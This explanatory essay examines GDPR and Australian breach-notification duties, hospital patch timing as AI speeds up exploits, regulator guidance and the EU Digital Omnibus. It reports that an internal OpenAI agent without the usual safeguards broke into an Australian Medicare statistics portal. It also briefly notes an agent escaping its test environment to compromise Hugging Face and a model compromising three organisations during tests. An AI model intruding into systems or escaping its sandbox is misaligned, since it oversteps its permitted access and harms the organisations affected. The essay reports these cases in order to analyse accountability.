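Attackers who break into hospital networks often take patients' records, and the hospital then has duties under data-protection law as well as cybersecurity law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to secure personal data and report breaches. These duties fall on whoever holds the data, not on whoever built the tool an attacker used. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency that ran the portal. Neither Australian nor European data-protection law would clearly have required the company to report sooner.

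### What the GDPR requires

The main security duties are in three articles:

- Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk. An organisation has to consider the state of the art, the cost, what it does with the data, and how likely and how severe the harm to people would be.
- Article 33 requires notice to the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk.
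- Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to if, for example, it had encrypted the data and the thief can't read it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A short investigation to establish this doesn't count towards the 72 hours.

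The GDPR doesn't define "state of the art". In German technical law, which has used the phrase for decades, it means measures that are more advanced than ordinary practice but already proven. Breaking any of the three articles can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides whether to fine public bodies such as state hospitals. Patients can also claim compensation.

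These duties bind controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it for them. A hospital is a controller, and a company that hosts its patient records is a processor. A company that only sells software to the hospital is neither. The GDPR's preamble says only that such companies should be encouraged to think about data protection.

When criminals use a model against a hospital, the model's developer is in much the same position as the software seller. The developer has duties for data it holds, such as its users' conversations. If a hospital sends patient records to a model on the developer's servers, the developer normally becomes a processor and has to secure them. If the developer's own agent copies records out of someone else's system, the developer is probably the controller of those copies, because it set the agent's task. It would struggle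 to find a legal ground for keeping them. Even then, the duty to report the break-in would fall on the organisation whose records were copied.

### A hospital that waits 20 days

Suppose a supplier releases a patch for a flaw in a hospital's patient-record server on 1 September 2026. With a good AI model, an attacker can turn the patch into a working exploit within hours. The hospital's staff read the notice the next day and schedule the update for 22 September. On 21 September, criminals get in through the flaw and copy 40,000 records.

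If the hospital is sure of this by noon on Monday, it has until noon on Thursday to notify the authority. It also has to tell the patients, since stolen medical records put them at high risk. It is much harder to say whether the hospital broke Article 32.

In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. The hospital will therefore need a record of what it decided in early September and why.

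The hospital has a reasonable case. Its 20 days are less than half the median time organisations took in 2025 to fix flaws known to be under attack. A faulty update could cut doctors off from patient records, and the GDPR also treats that loss of access as a security failure, so testing the patch is part of the hospital's duty. Attackers exploit so few recorded flaws that rushing every patch would exhaust the hospital's staff for little benefit.

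The patients' lawyers would reply that an industry's slow habits don't set the legal standard. They would ask whether outsiders could reach the server from the internet and, if so, why nobody restricted access to it on 2 September. Restricting access would have taken an hour or two and needed no testing of the patch. They would also note that the hospital saved the money while the patients bore most of the risk.

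Lack of access to Mythos 5 would be a weak defence for the hospital, because the supplier had already found and fixed the flaw. The hospital lacked a quick way to test the patch, and a public model could help with that on a copy of the system filled with invented patient records. But someone has to build the copy and judge the results, and many hospitals have nobody to do it. A regulator could more fairly expect such testing from a large hospital group than from a small clinic.

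Article 32 contains no formula for weighing cost against risk, but a rough calculation shows how faster exploits affect that balance. Suppose a break-in does €2 million of harm, mostly to patients. Installing the patch within 3 days costs €30,000 in overtime and carries a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that does €1 million of harm. Hurrying costs €30,000 + 0.02 × €1,000,000 = €50,000 on average. If the chance of a break-in is p per day, the chance over n days is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

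| Daily chance of a break-in | Over 20 days | Over 3 days | Harm avoided by hurrying | Cost of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.3 percent | about €34,000 | €50,000 |
| 0.5 percent | 9.5 percent | 1.5 percent | about €161,000 | €50,000 |

The hospital was right to wait if the daily chance is the lower one, but it should have hurried if the chance is the higher one, even though nothing about the hospital has changed. The two costs are equal when the chance is about 0.15 percent a day. All these figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real daily chance precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that level for a particular hospital.

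So the number of days is a poor test on its own. If the hospital assessed the flaw promptly, cut the server off from the internet and recorded why it needed 20 days, its security was probably adequate. If the server stayed open to outsiders and nobody looked at the risk until the scheduled date, the delay is hard to defend now that exploits can appear on the first day.

### What regulators have said

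New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has come closest to addressing this problem. On 21 May 2026 it published two letters, one of them about frontier AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026), companies should reassess how they rate the severity of flaws and review whether they need to find and fix them faster. They should also map the suppliers they depend on and have people check AI-generated code before it is used.

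The letters create no new legal duties, and neither law firm's account of them mentions a deadline in days. They may still lead to enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) warns that the department tends to follow guidance with targeted enforcement. The firm expects examiners to ask whether a company has documented its patching times and shortened them because of AI, so a bank that keeps its old 30-day cycle would need a reason for doing so. The firm also notes similar advice from a US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and from cybersecurity agencies in Singapore and Australia.

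European data-protection authorities do not appear to have published comparable guidance on AI-driven attacks, but some of their older advice is already strict. France's authority, the CNIL, tells organisations in its security guide to install critical updates on servers without delay. Taken literally, this advice would count against the hospital, but it doesn't settle how much testing is reasonable.

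The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security through its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Its best-known patching case concerned the credit agency Equifax, which attackers breached in 2017 through a flaw whose patch had been available for more than two months. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the FTC and other authorities. In January 2022 the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against the Log4j flaw.

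The FTC's 2026 inquiry targets developers. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry may clarify whether a developer can be liable to consumers for weak safeguards, but it is unlikely to establish how quickly a hospital should patch its systems.

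### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Documents tabled in parliament, and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), give this sequence in Australian time:

- 19 June 2026: An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
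- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check.
- 15 September: They confirmed that the flaw was real.
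- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had been told.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That report dates the break-in to 18 July, but Albanese dated it to 18 June, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Albanese's date fits the documents because it was still 18 June in the United States.

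The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, so Australia's data-breach notification rules do not apply. The case would have been harder if the portal had held identifiable records, so the table also applies the GDPR to a hypothetical European portal that held them.

| Who tells whom | The real case, under Australian privacy law | A European portal with patient records |
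|---|---|---|
| The agency tells the privacy regulator | No duty, as no personal data was involved | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| The agency tells the people affected | No duty | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
| A contractor hosting the portal tells the agency | No duty under the breach rules | Without undue delay |
| The agent's developer tells the agency | No clear duty | No clear duty |

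Under the GDPR, the European agency's 72-hour notification period would have started some time after the email arrived, perhaps on 15 September, when its staff confirmed the flaw. The agency did not know that anything had happened during the 83 days before the email, so the period would not have started then.

The last row is somewhat debatable. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm writing before the Medicare breach became public, suggests that an AI provider would generally have to describe an eligible data breach, say what information was involved, and recommend what people should do. But Australia's notification rules apply to information that an organisation holds, so they fit a provider that loses its own customers' data much better than one whose agent breaks into someone else's system.

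Criminal law doesn't easily fill the gap either. The firm notes that Australian prosecutors, like American ones, would have to prove intent. People whose data an agent took could sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but they would need evidence of recklessness, and only the developer is likely to have that evidence.

OpenAI had reported a similar case on 21 July, in which an agent escaped its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that a model had compromised three organisations during tests.

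### Duties for developers

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the company sent it where someone who finds a vulnerability would normally report it. But this would usually be classed as an incident, because the agent had already used the flaw. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that staff had thought of it as a technical matter, and that in retrospect contacting government officials directly would have been better. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company has since promised to report such incidents immediately and to intervene when agents can take unauthorised actions.

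A legal duty to notify would be firmer than a promise. Laws on model developers mostly require them to report incidents to regulators, but the organisation whose system an agent has entered needs to hear first. If developers had to tell that organisation within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion. The law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor agents that have internet access and keep their logs.

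That would cost a lot because there are billions of runs, but developers could start with agents that lack the usual safeguards. The duty should also specify a recipient who will read the message, such as the national cybersecurity team, in addition to the victim.

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, doubts that missing law is the main problem. In White's account, she said that AI companies calling for more regulation may not know "the extent to which they are regulated already". She is right about the data that developers hold, but existing privacy law does little to help Services Australia learn about a break-in from outside. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency also can't compel other organisations to tell it about breaches that affect credentials it issued, and that the federal auditor has recommended that the government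 consider arrangements for timely notice when a breach involves Medicare numbers. Such arrangements wouldn't have covered the June incident, which involved no Medicare numbers.

### Privacy International's critique

In its essay *Collateral Damage*, the London-based campaign group Privacy International asks whether the measures that satisfy the GDPR today are still enough when AI finds flaws so much faster. The group also objects to both ways access to Mythos has been decided, arguing that letting Anthropic lead has no democratic basis and that the US export order was a blunt reaction. It wants new forms of governance that protect the public interest, but it doesn't say what they should look like or what a hospital should do differently.

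The essay is more useful on centralisation. Governments are putting whole populations' data behind public websites and apps just as flaws in them are becoming easier to find. The statistics portal was harmless compared with Services Australia's other systems, which the Australian National Audit Office says hold information on about 27.5 million people.

The GDPR already requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Stricter enforcement of these rules would reduce the amount of data attackers can steal, however fast exploits appear. If the hospital in the example had moved half of its 40,000 records to an offline archive, the criminals would have stolen 20,000, even with the same 20-day delay. But doctors need old records, and the law often requires hospitals to keep them for years.

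Data-protection authorities could also answer the essay's main question by issuing guidance on what counts as adequate security. The CISA directive's risk-based deadlines would be a reasonable starting point. An organisation that met the deadline, or isolated the machine and recorded why it needed longer, could then presume it had complied. As with the directive itself, hospitals might rush to meet a deadline that doesn't suit them. Authorities would have to revise the guidance as models improve.

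### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering looser rules on reporting breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, organisations would have to notify the data-protection authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Commission also proposed a common form and a single EU website, run by ENISA, for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, reporting is expected to fall by up to 80 percent.

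None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that they want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report. But they rejected the single EU website. Each country would instead have its own entry point, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

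The extra day matters least. In the hospital example, the deadline would move from noon on Thursday to noon on Friday. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects very little difference for most companies, because the first report is always sketchy and the details follow.

Raising the threshold could do more harm. The hospital would still have to report its stolen medical records. But suppose attackers use one flaw to take staff contact lists from 200 clinics. Each clinic might reasonably decide that its own breach falls short of high risk. The authority would then receive no reports, and might miss a campaign that could reach patient records next. AI makes this more likely if it lets attackers try the same flaw on many small targets with little effort.

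Most of the saving could come from simpler filing, without a higher reporting threshold. *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports a single entry point provided that it doesn't lower reporting requirements. National entry points would spare a hospital from reporting one attack to several authorities in its own country, but a company that works in ten countries could still have to use ten systems. Denmark told the other governments that it would have preferred more simplification, according to comments published by the Council of the EU. Separate national systems would, however, avoid storing every report in one place, where an attacker could steal them all.

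The common form may be the most useful part. The European Data Protection Board adopted a draft in June and took comments until 5 August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. If the form asked for the CVE number of any flaw the attackers used and the date its patch came out, authorities could learn how often a 20-day delay leads to a breach. They could then use that evidence, which they largely lack now, to write guidance on adequate security.

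### Records seen during security research

Searching for flaws can also expose personal data. A researcher who opens a patient's record to confirm a flaw in a hospital's booking site is handling health data. The GDPR generally forbids this without a specific exception, and none of the exceptions fits a freelance bug hunter well. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by testing with accounts they created, stopping at the first real record, and leaving names out of the report.

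An AI agent that tests a flaw by requesting a full list from a database may copy 5,000 records to the AI developer's servers in seconds. The researcher would then have to get the developer to delete its copies too, so an agent needs a strict limit on how many records it can retrieve.

The hospital has to decide whether such access is a breach. The access was probably authorised if the hospital's disclosure policy allowed the test; otherwise it was a breach, even though the researcher meant well. A prompt report and proof of deletion may make the risk low enough that the hospital needs only to keep an internal record. The Omnibus's higher threshold would give hospitals less reason to turn researchers away, because they would worry less about having to notify the authority. A narrow exception for good-faith research would do the same without hiding the 200 clinics' breaches.
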